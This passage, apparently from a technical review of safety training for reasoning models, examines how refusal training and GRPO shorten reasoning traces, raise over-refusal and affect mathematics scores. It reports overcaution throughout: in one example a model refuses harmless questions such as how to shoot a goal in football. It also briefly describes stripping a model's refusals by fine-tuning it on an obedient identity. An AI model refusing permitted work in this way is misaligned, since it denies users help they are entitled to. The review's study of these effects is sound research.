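The effect reverses for responses with a negative advantage. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), citing Liu and colleagues, notes that short bad responses are penalised more heavily than long ones. Training only on good responses therefore favours short ones, while training only on bad responses favours long ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that these two effects roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias matters little.

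That seems reasonable for mathematics, where wrong answers come in all lengths. It's less convincing for harmful prompts, because a one-line refusal is never penalised. Training therefore strongly raises the probability of the shortest responses and never strongly lowers it.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Using it to train only on harmful prompts would show how much of the shortening comes from GRPO's formula. Some shortening should remain, because bare refusals would still have a higher average advantage than responses with long traces.

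### The harmful-only run

The best-known example of refusal collapse in a reasoning model comes from an early experiment by Kim and colleagues that preceded their final method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). They started with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with no reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 answered 1,000 harmful prompts four times each. They discarded the responses with empty reasoning traces and fine-tuned the small model on the remaining 3,600 or so. To keep the model's responses varied, they trained it for only three epochs at a low learning rate. After this warm-up, the model wrote long, repetitive traces.

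Kim and colleagues then trained the warmed-up model with reinforcement learning. The final method used GRPO with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, three passes through 2,000 prompts and up to 4,096 tokens per response. They list no separate settings for the harmful-only run. An automated search produced some of the harmful prompts by disguising requests in slang, dialect, role play or computer code and keeping the ones that worked best against the warmed-up model.

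When the model was trained only on harmful prompts with only the safety reward, that reward soon levelled off and the model's responses became much shorter. Kim and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where better performance tends to come with longer responses. They also report that the model refused harmless and ambiguous prompts, and print its response to "How do I shoot a goal in football?" The reasoning trace includes the possibility that the user may just want to improve. It also includes the possibility that the question is about a video game, with the conclusion that instructions would be risky even then. In its final answer, the model praises teamwork and fair play and offers to help with rules or techniques, but doesn't explain how to shoot.

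Kim and colleagues call this minimal reasoning, but the trace has roughly 230 words, not many fewer than the roughly 290 in their final model's trace for the same question. One pair of samples is weak evidence about averages, and the length curve does drop steeply. Still, this trace runs to several paragraphs and includes an innocent reading of the question before ending in a refusal, so over-refusal evidently doesn't require the model to stop thinking.

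Another sample fits the second premise much better. When the warm-up data included empty traces, the trained model answered the football question with an empty trace and a one-sentence refusal. Kim and colleagues conclude that harmful-only RL settles on the shortest reasoning that the model saw in warm-up. They illustrate this with samples and don't compare trace lengths in the two stages, but it makes sense given how GRPO works. The reward can only reinforce responses that the model samples, so if the model practically never skips thinking, no group contains an empty trace to reinforce.

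The reward is therefore only partly responsible for the worst outcome. Models trained with the same reward deflected after some thought in one case and refused with no thought in the other because their warm-up data differed.

Kim and Kumar returned to the problem a year later and argued that a single reward for the whole response can't separate good reasoning steps from bad ones when the final answers are alike. They also argued that reasoning about safety is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. The football trace reads like one. Their main evidence, from the same four open models, is that traces on harmful prompts mostly stay harmless throughout, meaning the models rarely explore a harmful reading and then recover from it. This doesn't show that the reasoning is a rubber stamp, because a harmless trace can still determine the answer. A better test would be to change or remove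 the trace and see whether the model's decision stays the same.

### Refusals that ignore the prompt

Kim and colleagues suggested that one generic refusal may be easier to learn than a response fitted to each prompt. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested something close to this by using supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3-8B on a mixture of ordinary and harmful requests. They paired each harmful request with the same refusal every time, the same unrelated sentence every time, or a safe response written for that prompt.

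The model learned both fixed texts within about 100 steps and reproduced them almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts it had not seen in training. Learning to refuse was about as easy as learning to say something irrelevant. In both cases, the model only has to detect whether the prompt is harmful and can ignore everything else in it.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also compared how strongly each kind of response would change the model's weights during training. They used the same four harmful prompts to compute the output layer's gradient, which gives the direction and strength of that change.

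| Response used in training | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Fixed unrelated sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
| Response written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.3 |

The loss is high on text the model would have been unlikely to write itself. The fixed refusal produced gradients eight times as large as those from a response written for the prompt. If reasoning models behave the same way, DirectRefusal's one fixed thought produced much larger gradients than SafeChain's long traces did, which would help to explain the difference in safety tax. The changes to the weights would differ by less than the gradients do, because common optimisers rescale the gradients.

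This is only indirect evidence about reasoning models. The models in the study don't write reasoning traces, the training data included ordinary requests, and the aim was to learn why later training erases refusals so easily. On XSTest, a model trained on fixed refusals and one trained on prompt-specific responses refused safe prompts at similar rates. So the study supports the idea that fixed refusals are easy to learn, but not that they cause over-refusal.

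### Shorter first, then worse

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a model that learned to give bare answers and got worse at reasoning elsewhere. Its training example was a geometry problem, which the study calls "harmful" because training on it damaged the model, not because it contained a dangerous request.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on only this one problem for 58 steps of GRPO. A response earned a reward if its final answer was correct. Some responses gave only a boxed 40, with no working, and were rewarded. Average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46, mostly in the first 20 steps. Accuracy then fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC, another American mathematics competition.

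Rewarding the model for a bare answer to one prompt damaged its reasoning on hundreds of others, which is nearly the evidence required to support the argument. The result also suggests that developers should watch response length during training, because it may fall before benchmark scores do.

But the parallel is limited for two reasons. Both the training problem and the tests were mathematics, and a habit of skipping the working should carry over more easily from geometry to algebra than from refusals to algebra. The reward also favoured the shortcut much more strongly than a safety reward does. The problem was one of a group that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts. When one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. A lucky guess with no working therefore gets a higher advantage than nearly every attempt to work the problem out,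 whereas a bare refusal gets only the same reward as a reasoned one.

The same study included 30 runs that each trained on a single problem, ten each with easy, medium and hard problems. In all twenty runs with easy and medium problems, the reward rose to 0.99 or more, and MATH-500 accuracy ended above the untrained model's 64.0%. With the hard problems, accuracy rose in four runs and fell in five, in one case to 48.0%. Training on a single prompt until the reward is nearly perfect is therefore fairly safe in itself, and the damage depends on which responses earn the reward.

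### Entropy loss in ordinary reasoning training

Refusal collapse has a milder relative in ordinary training on mathematics, where researchers call it entropy collapse. Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and high if many tokens are about equally likely. According to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), entropy under GRPO often drops early and keeps falling towards zero, so the model becomes deterministic too soon and explores too little. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that low entropy throughout training is associated with worse performance, while a drop only in the last steps has little effect.

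Training narrows a model's output distribution somewhat even when every prompt requires reasoning, so harmful prompts don't cause all of the narrowing. But this loss of entropy can't explain why responses get short. It leads to short refusals only if they earn reward. R1-Zero's responses grew longer over thousands of steps of GRPO, and a model can write a very long proof while giving each token a probability close to 1.

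Entropy loss can also be mostly limited to harmful prompts. Jia and colleagues trained R1-7B with RL on the safety prompts from STAR-1, then measured entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a trace may change direction. It fell from 0.24 to 0.09 on harmful prompts, but only from 3.12 to 3.00 on AIME problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 46.3% to 49.5%, and accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed. Qwen3-8B also kept its mathematics scores after the same training, though it lost about a point on GPQA.

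Jia and colleagues' result is good evidence that RL on safety prompts can preserve mathematical ability. It doesn't test the first premise, because they used a different reward, which came from a general preference model that scored the trace and answer together. A bare refusal may well have scored poorly. They also used a different RL algorithm, REINFORCE++, so we can't attribute the contrast with Kim and colleagues' run to the reward alone.

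### What the first two premises establish

Kim and colleagues' run is open to objection as evidence of eroded reasoning because they report no reasoning test scores for the model trained only on harmful prompts. They show only that it gave shorter responses and refused harmless questions. The models they tested on GPQA, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro were all trained on prompts that were half harmless.

I think the objection is right, and the missing score is only part of the problem. The 1.5B model had never learned to reason at length about mathematics. It learned to write long traces during a warm-up on only harmful prompts, so when Kim and colleagues write that its reasoning capabilities degenerated, they are describing a recently learned way of thinking about requests. Even a poor mathematics score would be weak evidence of what happens to a model like R1-7B, which has far more reasoning ability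 to lose.

The closest figures come from Sun and colleagues, who trained models using GRPO with a single safe-or-unsafe reward and found a safety tax of one to four points. This result weakens the argument whether or not those models collapsed into short refusals on harmful prompts. If they did, the collapse did little harm to their mathematics. If they didn't, then a reward that accepts bare refusals doesn't always cause refusal collapse.

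The first premise holds for any reward that depends only on whether the final answer is safe. It understates the problem, since early in training a bare refusal scores better than the average response with a long trace. The second premise is too strong. Harmful-only RL with such a reward can push a model towards the shortest responses it already gives to harmful prompts, and the model stops thinking altogether only if some of those responses have empty traces. The arithmetic of GRPO makes this plausible for other models, but the only direct evidence comes from one small model trained by one team.

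Whether a model gets worse at mathematics depends on how far the changes it learns on harmful prompts carry over to its other abilities, which neither premise covers.

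## Forgetting as drift from the original model

The same weights process every prompt, so training a model to refuse requests for pickpocketing tips can change how it handles algebra. The size of this effect depends on how similarly the model processes the two kinds of prompt.

A toy example shows how training only on harmful prompts could change a model's behavior on mathematics. Suppose the model's chance of skipping its reasoning depends on a score, $a + bh$, where $h$ is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for mathematics problems. On harmful prompts the score is $a + b$, so ordinary gradient steps raise both numbers equally. If training raises that score by 8, $a$ and $b$ each rise by 4, and the score on mathematics, which is just $a$, also rises by 4. Under the standard logistic formula for turning scores into probabilities, a rise from −6 to −2 increases the chance of skipping the reasoning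 on a mathematics problem from 0.2% to 12%, even though the training data contained no mathematics.

A real model has billions of weights, and it may represent a theft and a quadratic equation so differently that training on prompts about theft barely changes how it solves equations. "How to blow up a balloon" is more like a harmful request, at least in its wording, so this training should cause over-refusal more readily than worse mathematics. The third premise is that it causes both.

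### Forgetting, drift and the two directions of KL

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network learns something new. Researchers have studied it since the late 1980s. They usually measure it as a fall in test scores, so the term covers both abilities that are gone and abilities the model merely no longer uses. Drift is the distance between the trained model and the original. Researchers can measure it in the weights, or by comparing the models' internal activity or outputs on the training prompts or other prompts.

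The KL divergence measures drift in outputs, and its value depends on which model comes first. Suppose the original model answers a harmful prompt with a reasoned refusal half the time and a bare refusal the other half. After training, it gives the reasoned refusal only 1% of the time. The forward KL averages over the original model's answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 1.61$$

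The reverse KL averages over the trained model's answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.5}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.5}\approx 0.64$$

If reasoned refusals become another hundred times rarer, the forward KL rises to 3.91 but the reverse KL only to 0.69. The forward KL grows without limit as a behavior of the original model disappears, while the reverse KL levels off here because bare refusals were already common in the original model. GRPO's penalty uses the reverse KL, so it protects only weakly against refusal collapse in a model that already gives many bare refusals.

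### What predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes a search for a measure of drift that predicts forgetting. The researchers needed many complete training runs, so they did most of this work on a tiny image classifier. They first trained it to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even number, and tested how well it still recognised clothing. This made many ways of labelling the digits equally correct, just as many different refusals are equally safe.

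The forward KL between the original and trained classifiers, measured only on the digits, predicted forgetting on clothing with an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL had an $R^2$ of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights or internal activity had moved were much worse predictors, with values from 0.34 to 0.58. In language models, the forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

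This would be useful for safety training, because a developer could measure drift on the harmful prompts, without a mathematics test. It would also link the second premise to the third. Refusal collapse is a large drift on harmful prompts, so a model that collapsed should also have forgotten more mathematics. But Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why drift on one task should disrupt another, and they didn't train any model on refusals.

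In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship. The correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation. Training a 1B Llama model on arithmetic puzzles with RL produced a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while supervised training on instruction-following produced a KL of 61.1 and a 26-point drop on other tasks. KL may not be comparable across tasks if some call for longer responses, but even within a single task, higher KL did not always come with more forgetting. When the same model was trained on general-knowledge questions using its own earlier answers, the KL was 39.3 and the drop was 34.6 points. With a larger model's answers, the KL was higher (48.4) and the drop was smaller (28.9 points).

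Drift on the training prompts distinguishes RL from supervised fine-tuning fairly well, but it poorly predicts which of two fine-tuning runs will do more damage.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Both teams found that models forget much less after RL than after SFT. Chen and colleagues trained each model on one task and tested it on the others, plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. Their SFT examples came from a 70B Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the rest, in percentage points, for two of their four models. A negative drop is an improvement.

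| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

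In a separate test of chat quality, before the Llama model was trained on arithmetic puzzles, judges preferred its replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This rate fell to 0% after SFT on the puzzles but was 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles.

RL differs from SFT in several ways, and the two teams tried to find out which one matters. GRPO makes bad responses less likely as well as making good ones more likely. To test whether this affects forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on chemistry questions. An RL method that learned only from correct responses caused as little forgetting as GRPO, while an offline method that also used incorrect responses caused about as much as SFT. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty and found little change, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with an older method that has no group-based advantages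 also led to little forgetting. The remaining difference is that RL trains on-policy, on text the model has just written itself.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by noting that on-policy training can only reweight responses the model already gives. For example, the eight responses to the wallet question in the last section were two bare refusals, four refusals after long traces, and two sets of tips for pickpockets. Deleting the tips and rescaling raises the share of bare refusals from a quarter to a third. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that always earn the reward, the rescaled one has the smallest reverse KL from the original model, which here is $\log(8/6) \approx 0.29$. A model that gave only the bare refusal would be just as safe, but at a distance of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. They also prove that an idealised form of RL ends at this closest solution.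 SFT instead moves the model towards its training examples, even if the original model would almost never have written anything like them.

If forgetting depends on how close a model stays to the original, SFT on examples that keep it close should do as well as RL. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this with their image classifier. They worked out which correct labels were closest to its original outputs, and the classifier forgot even less after SFT on those labels than after RL.

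Chen and colleagues give a different explanation, in which forward and reverse KL compare the trained model with an ideal target instead of with the original model. SFT minimises the forward KL, which penalises a model for missing any part of the target, while RL minimises the reverse KL, which penalises it for producing anything outside the target. As these penalties might suggest, SFT preserved more in a simulation where the model's outputs form a single hump. After moving most of the way to the new task, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump, and RL 0.70. But when the model started with two humps, one for old knowledge and one near the new task, RL moved the second and left the first largely alone, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. RL also began to forget when the new task was far enough away.

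This simulation has only a few parameters, so it gives an intuition but can't establish what happens in a language model. It suggests that safety training is a favourable case for RL, since most reasoning models already refuse some harmful requests.

Text that a model wrote before training soon stops being on-policy, because training changes the model. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when they generated the training examples only once, from the original model. Generating new examples at the start of each pass through the data was enough to remove most of the forgetting.

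### Safety examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that safety training damages reasoning because the training text comes from another model or a fixed template. In their method, DGR (distribution-grounded refinement), the model to be trained first rewrites the examples. It is told to restate the reasoning in each existing trace in its own words, and it rewrites the final answer separately. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains comments about the rewriting task, DGR uses the original text instead.

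They tried this with s1.1-7B on three datasets. The table gives the model's average accuracy on GPQA, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), with the percentage of safe responses in brackets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% accuracy, and 38.3% of its responses were safe.

| Dataset | Original examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 (99.5) | 48.7 (96.3) |
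| R1-ACT | 21.1 (98.4) | 42.3 (98.4) |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 (98.4) | 44.1 (98.1) |

Rewriting the refusals in DirectRefusal cut the safety tax from 39.3 points to 9.1. The larger s1.1-32B showed a similar pattern on a slightly different set of tests, where accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original refusals and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

It's hard to tell how much of this comes from wording that suits the model, because rewriting also replaces one fixed sentence with text that varies and is probably longer. Rewriting recovered only 3.4 points for STAR-1, whose traces already discuss each request, but 21.2 for R1-ACT, whose traces follow a rigid three-step pattern. The two datasets that did the most damage also have the most uniform text, so uniformity may matter as much as who wrote the text. R1-ACT also includes harmless prompts, so a loss of this size doesn't require training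 only on harmful ones.

Xie and colleagues also measured drift by comparing the trained model's answers to MATH-500 with the original model's. Similarity and accuracy both fell as they added DirectRefusal examples, and both rose as they rewrote more of those examples. But a model that stops working through math problems will write different answers, so the lower similarity partly reflects the lost ability and can't explain it. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring drift on the training prompts.

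The tests had the same 5,000-token limit, which makes the exact figures less reliable. Guessing on MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions should score about 10%, but the model trained on R1-ACT scored 4.3%, and the one trained on rewritten STAR-1 examples scored 7.6%. Many of their responses must have had no answer the scorer could read, and running out of tokens is a likely reason.

The main result holds without MMLU-Pro. On the other three tests, average accuracy was 67.4% before training, 20.9% after DirectRefusal and 58.2% after the rewritten version. A model that produces very little reasoning is unlikely to reach the length limit, so truncated traces don't explain the 20.9%. They may well have lowered the other two scores, in which case the true loss of accuracy from DirectRefusal is even larger. The filter could also have slightly inflated DGR's score, since it removed the longest traces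 from the training data and so favoured reasoning that fits within the test's limit.

*ThinkSafe* drops the outside examples altogether. For each harmful prompt, the model receives an added instruction to refuse because the prompt is harmful, then writes its own reasoning trace and refusal. For harmless prompts, it answers as usual. A safety classifier discards unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest with the extra instruction removed. The idea is that many reasoning models can still recognise harmful requests and only need prompting to refuse them.

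Perplexity measures how predictable the training text is to the model before training, and a value of 1 would mean perfect prediction. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on its own traces and 7.35 on STAR-1's. Across seven models from 0.6B to 8B, training on self-generated traces lowered a model's average reasoning accuracy by at most one point, and raised it in four.

The best evidence that training on another model's text does damage comes from an experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model each trained on safety data that the other had written by the same procedure. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy fell 22.6 points, from 64.9% to about 42%, well below the DeepSeek model's own 53.8%. Imitating a weaker model therefore can't account for the whole loss.

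However, all these runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. With LoRA, even DirectRefusal lowered these models' scores by less than five points, so LoRA probably accounts for some of the reduction in forgetting attributed to self-generated text. It may also explain why *ThinkSafe*'s models forgot so little while Chen and colleagues' models forgot more, although both were trained on text generated once at the start.

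### Correcting the model on its own responses

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates all the weights, without the LoRA restriction. It compares training on self-generated examples with a new method, OPSA, using the same pool of prompts. In OPSA, the model generates a fresh response to each prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, receives the same response plus an extra instruction that the model being trained doesn't get. For harmful prompts the instruction is to refuse, and for harmless ones it is to help. At every token, training moves the model's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

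The correction is large when the model is about to begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" and the teacher would begin with a refusal, but almost nothing changes where they agree. Fu and colleagues found that the disagreement peaked in the first ten tokens of a response and faded after about thirty. SFT instead gives every token in an example the same weight, including hundreds that have little to do with the decision to refuse.

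The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics tests, GPQA and two programming tests. SafeChain's examples come from an outside model.

| Model | Before | SafeChain examples | Self-generated examples | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
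| DeepSeek 8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

On average, OPSA scored 3.0 points higher than training on self-generated examples. More than half of that comes from one test, HumanEval, where the gap was 8.7 points. The gap was only 0.9 and 1.5 points on the two mathematics tests. Oddly, both OPSA and SafeChain's examples raised Qwen3-8B's HumanEval scores by about ten points, so part of the gap may be a difference in how the models formatted their code.

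OPSA trains on both harmful and harmless prompts. On the harmless ones, its teacher trains the model back towards the original model's helpful answers. This directly limits drift, so OPSA's results can't show that on-policy text alone would be enough.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to that test in *EOPSA*, because their training objective uses only harmful prompts. They argue that much of the training in methods like OPSA is wasted and some of it is harmful, for two reasons. First, the teacher has to continue from whatever the model has already written, and the further an unsafe response has gone, the less often the teacher can turn it into a refusal. Second, the hidden instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the disagreement, and 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety.

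EOPSA therefore limits how much the model writes, starting at 128 tokens and allowing more once the teacher can rescue at least 75% of longer responses. It also trains only on the roughly 2% of tokens where the teacher's first choice marks a turn towards caution, such as "But" where the model would have written "First". Average scores on mathematics, science and programming are shown below.

| Model | Before | GRPO | Self-generated examples | OPSA | EOPSA |
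|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.8 | 60.0 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| R1-7B | 66.7 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |

EOPSA lost at most 1.1 points. But OPSA did slightly worse than training on self-generated examples on two of the three models, so the advantage Fu and colleagues found for on-policy training did not replicate well here. Most of these gaps are small, and scores on individual tests often varied by one to three points between runs.

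Liu and colleagues' results also support only half of the third premise. Training on harmful prompts made the models more likely to refuse harmless ones, but it had little effect on their mathematics. After EOPSA, R1-7B refused 14.6% of harmless prompts, up from 1.4%, while its reasoning average didn't fall. The two Qwen models' refusals of harmless prompts also rose, by five or six points.

### Reinforcement learning on safety prompts

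Jia and colleagues compared SFT and RL using the safety dataset STAR-1. SFT used its prompts and responses, while RL used only the prompts. Using a safety dataset doesn't necessarily mean training only on harmful prompts, since datasets such as SafeChain can include many harmless ones.

Jia and colleagues emphasise GPQA, where R1-7B went from 49.2% to 47.5% after SFT and to 49.7% after RL. They interpret this as SFT causing forgetting and RL preserving the model's knowledge. This is weak evidence, since the drop after SFT amounts to about three questions. The order was also reversed on Qwen3-8B, which went from 59.5% to 59.8% after SFT and to 58.3% after RL. Averaged over all four reasoning tests, R1-7B scored 54.5% both before and after SFT, so there was no overall forgetting for RL to prevent, though RL raised the average to 55.9%.

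The same dataset, STAR-1, lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment. They used a learning rate ten times as high, and s1.1-7B isn't one of DeepSeek's models, whereas R1-7B and STAR-1's traces both derive from DeepSeek-R1. Other SFT datasets did lower scores in Jia and colleagues' tests. R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 74.2% to 60.1%, and SafeChain lowered it to 67.6%.

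### If RL forgets less, why did harmful-only RL collapse?

Kim and colleagues' harmful-only run used RL on the model's own responses, and those responses still shrank. This collapse doesn't by itself contradict *RL's Razor*, because it is a change in how the model responds to harmful prompts, and training was supposed to change those responses. Forgetting would show up in mathematics, which Kim and colleagues didn't test for that run.

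The collapse conflicts with the theorem about the closest solution. In the wallet example, bare refusals can rise only from a quarter of responses to a third under the theorem, while complete collapse would take them to 100%. The proof assumes that each round of training reweights the current responses by their reward and then fits the model to the result, both exactly. GRPO takes approximate steps based on a few samples, and as the last section explained, it can favour short refusals and settle on one of several equally good answers. So GRPO can start close to the original model and still drift far from it over many steps.

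Whether this drift does harm depends on the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues also used GRPO without a KL penalty, but on questions where the model had to find the right answer or action. If their models narrowed to one style of response, that style still solved problems. A reward that only measures safety gives full marks to a safe response even if it contains no reasoning. On-policy training keeps each step close to what the model already does, but it can't make the model keep a habit that isn't rewarded. Kim and colleagues also trained their model with SFT on harmful prompts before RL, so it had already drifted when RL began.

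The studies can be sorted by these two factors to compare their effects on reasoning. The figures are ranges of safety taxes in points, excluding the LoRA runs.

| Training text | A bare refusal is enough | Training also favours reasoning or helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples from elsewhere | 21 to 39 (DirectRefusal) | 0 to 17 (STAR-1) |
| The model's own current responses | 1 to 4 (Sun and colleagues' GRPO with a safe-or-unsafe reward) | 0 to 4 (OPSA, Jia and colleagues' RL) |

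Sun and colleagues' GRPO runs, covered earlier, had taxes of 0.9 to 3.7 points, and the GRPO runs by Liu and colleagues lost one to three points. When a model trains on fixed examples, the tax depends heavily on whether they contain reasoning. When it trains on its own responses, the tax is small even if the reward accepts a bare refusal. This comparison is rough because the results come from different models, tests and learning rates, and RL often uses much lower learning rates than SFT. Still, Chen and colleagues found a large advantage for RL when they used the same prompts for both methods.

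The second half of the third premise therefore has little support for RL, since a model can develop a habit of refusing harmful requests without losing much mathematical ability. SFT on short, uniform refusals does large damage, and drift from the original model is a plausible part of the explanation.

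## Is the ability lost or only hidden?

In tests by Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B's score on MATH-500 fell from 81.4% to 10.2% after fine-tuning on DirectRefusal. Under the fourth premise, a drop like this counts as lost ability, but the score alone isn't enough to establish that.

### Four ways to fail one question

Suppose a safety-trained model has to find the last three digits of $7^{2026}$ on a test. The last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps, and 2026 is 6 more than a multiple of 20, so the answer is 649, the last three digits of $7^6 = 117{,}649$. The model could score zero in four ways.

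- *It refuses.* The trace consists of "I should not answer this question!" and the answer is an apology.
- *It answers without thinking.* The trace is empty and the answer is 343, which is just $7^3$.
- *It breaks the format.* The model finds the cycle and arrives at 649, but doesn't put the number in the box where the scoring program looks.
- *It can't solve the problem.* The model writes a long trace, never finds the cycle, and gives a different wrong number on every attempt.

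The ability is lost only in the last case. If the model refuses or skips its thinking, the ability may be hidden, and it no longer shows in the score but returns with a different prompt or brief retraining. If only the format is broken, a more lenient scoring rule would be enough to detect the ability.

A model can fail in different ways on different questions, so researchers need to count each kind of failure. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) separate what a model can do when prompted ideally, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. Refusals of ordinary arithmetic problems count as default behaviour, and answers that a program can't read count as failures to follow instructions. They applied this framework to models fine-tuned on legal and medical text, but it would suit safety training just as well.

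Reasoning scores are hard to interpret without a count of the questions the model refused. DirectRefusal training lowered s1.1-7B's GPQA score from 39.9% to 25.8%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model may have been guessing. But it would also score about 26% if it refused 35% of the questions and answered the rest as well as before.

Refusal on that scale is possible, since the trained model refused about half of the safe prompts in XSTest, often by repeating the fixed sentence from its training data. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found similar rates for R1-7B, which refused 1.6% of the safe XSTest prompts before safety training and 36.4% or 41.2% after it, depending on the training method. But XSTest's safe prompts are worded to look harmful, so the trained model could refuse science questions much less often.

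Skipping the trace should mainly hurt performance on hard problems. In *AdaptThink* (2025), a reasoning model forced to close its trace immediately still did about as well as usual on math problems at the three easiest levels. But DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-7B's score from 81.0% to 26.6% even on GSM8K's grade-school problems, so the missing trace probably doesn't explain the whole drop. s1.1-7B may also have omitted the working from its answers. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), models with an empty trace still wrote out a solution before giving the final answer.

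### Spurious forgetting

The best evidence that a model can keep its knowledge despite a large drop in accuracy comes from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a new language model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of the second task, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

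To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers copied it at different points in training, retrained each copy on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for copies from the end of the second task. The retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the test questions, because one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. At most about four points of the original drop of roughly ninety were therefore real loss.

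Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They attribute it to a decline in "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a task, not its safety. The first 150 steps mostly reversed changes from the earlier question-answering training, particularly in the model's bottom layers, which process the input first. Freezing those layers raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned the new task almost perfectly. Keeping 20% of the old questions in the training data raised accuracy to 77%. Freezing therefore prevents only part of the decline, even when nearly all the knowledge survives.

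In their safety experiment, the model lost its refusals rather than its reasoning, the reverse of the safety tax. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. When they froze the bottom six layers during the first round of training, the jailbreak rate was about 1%, compared with nearly 100% without freezing.

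This makes it plausible that safety training hides reasoning ability, but it is far from direct evidence. Refusing requires one decision, usually at the start of a response, while solving a hard problem requires hundreds of correct steps. Damage too small to affect refusals could therefore still ruin a proof.

### When hidden knowledge becomes lost knowledge

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that recall of forgotten facts can partly recover without retraining on them. They trained a model on two groups of fictional people, A and B, whose cities, employers and other details came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from B's lists. Recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

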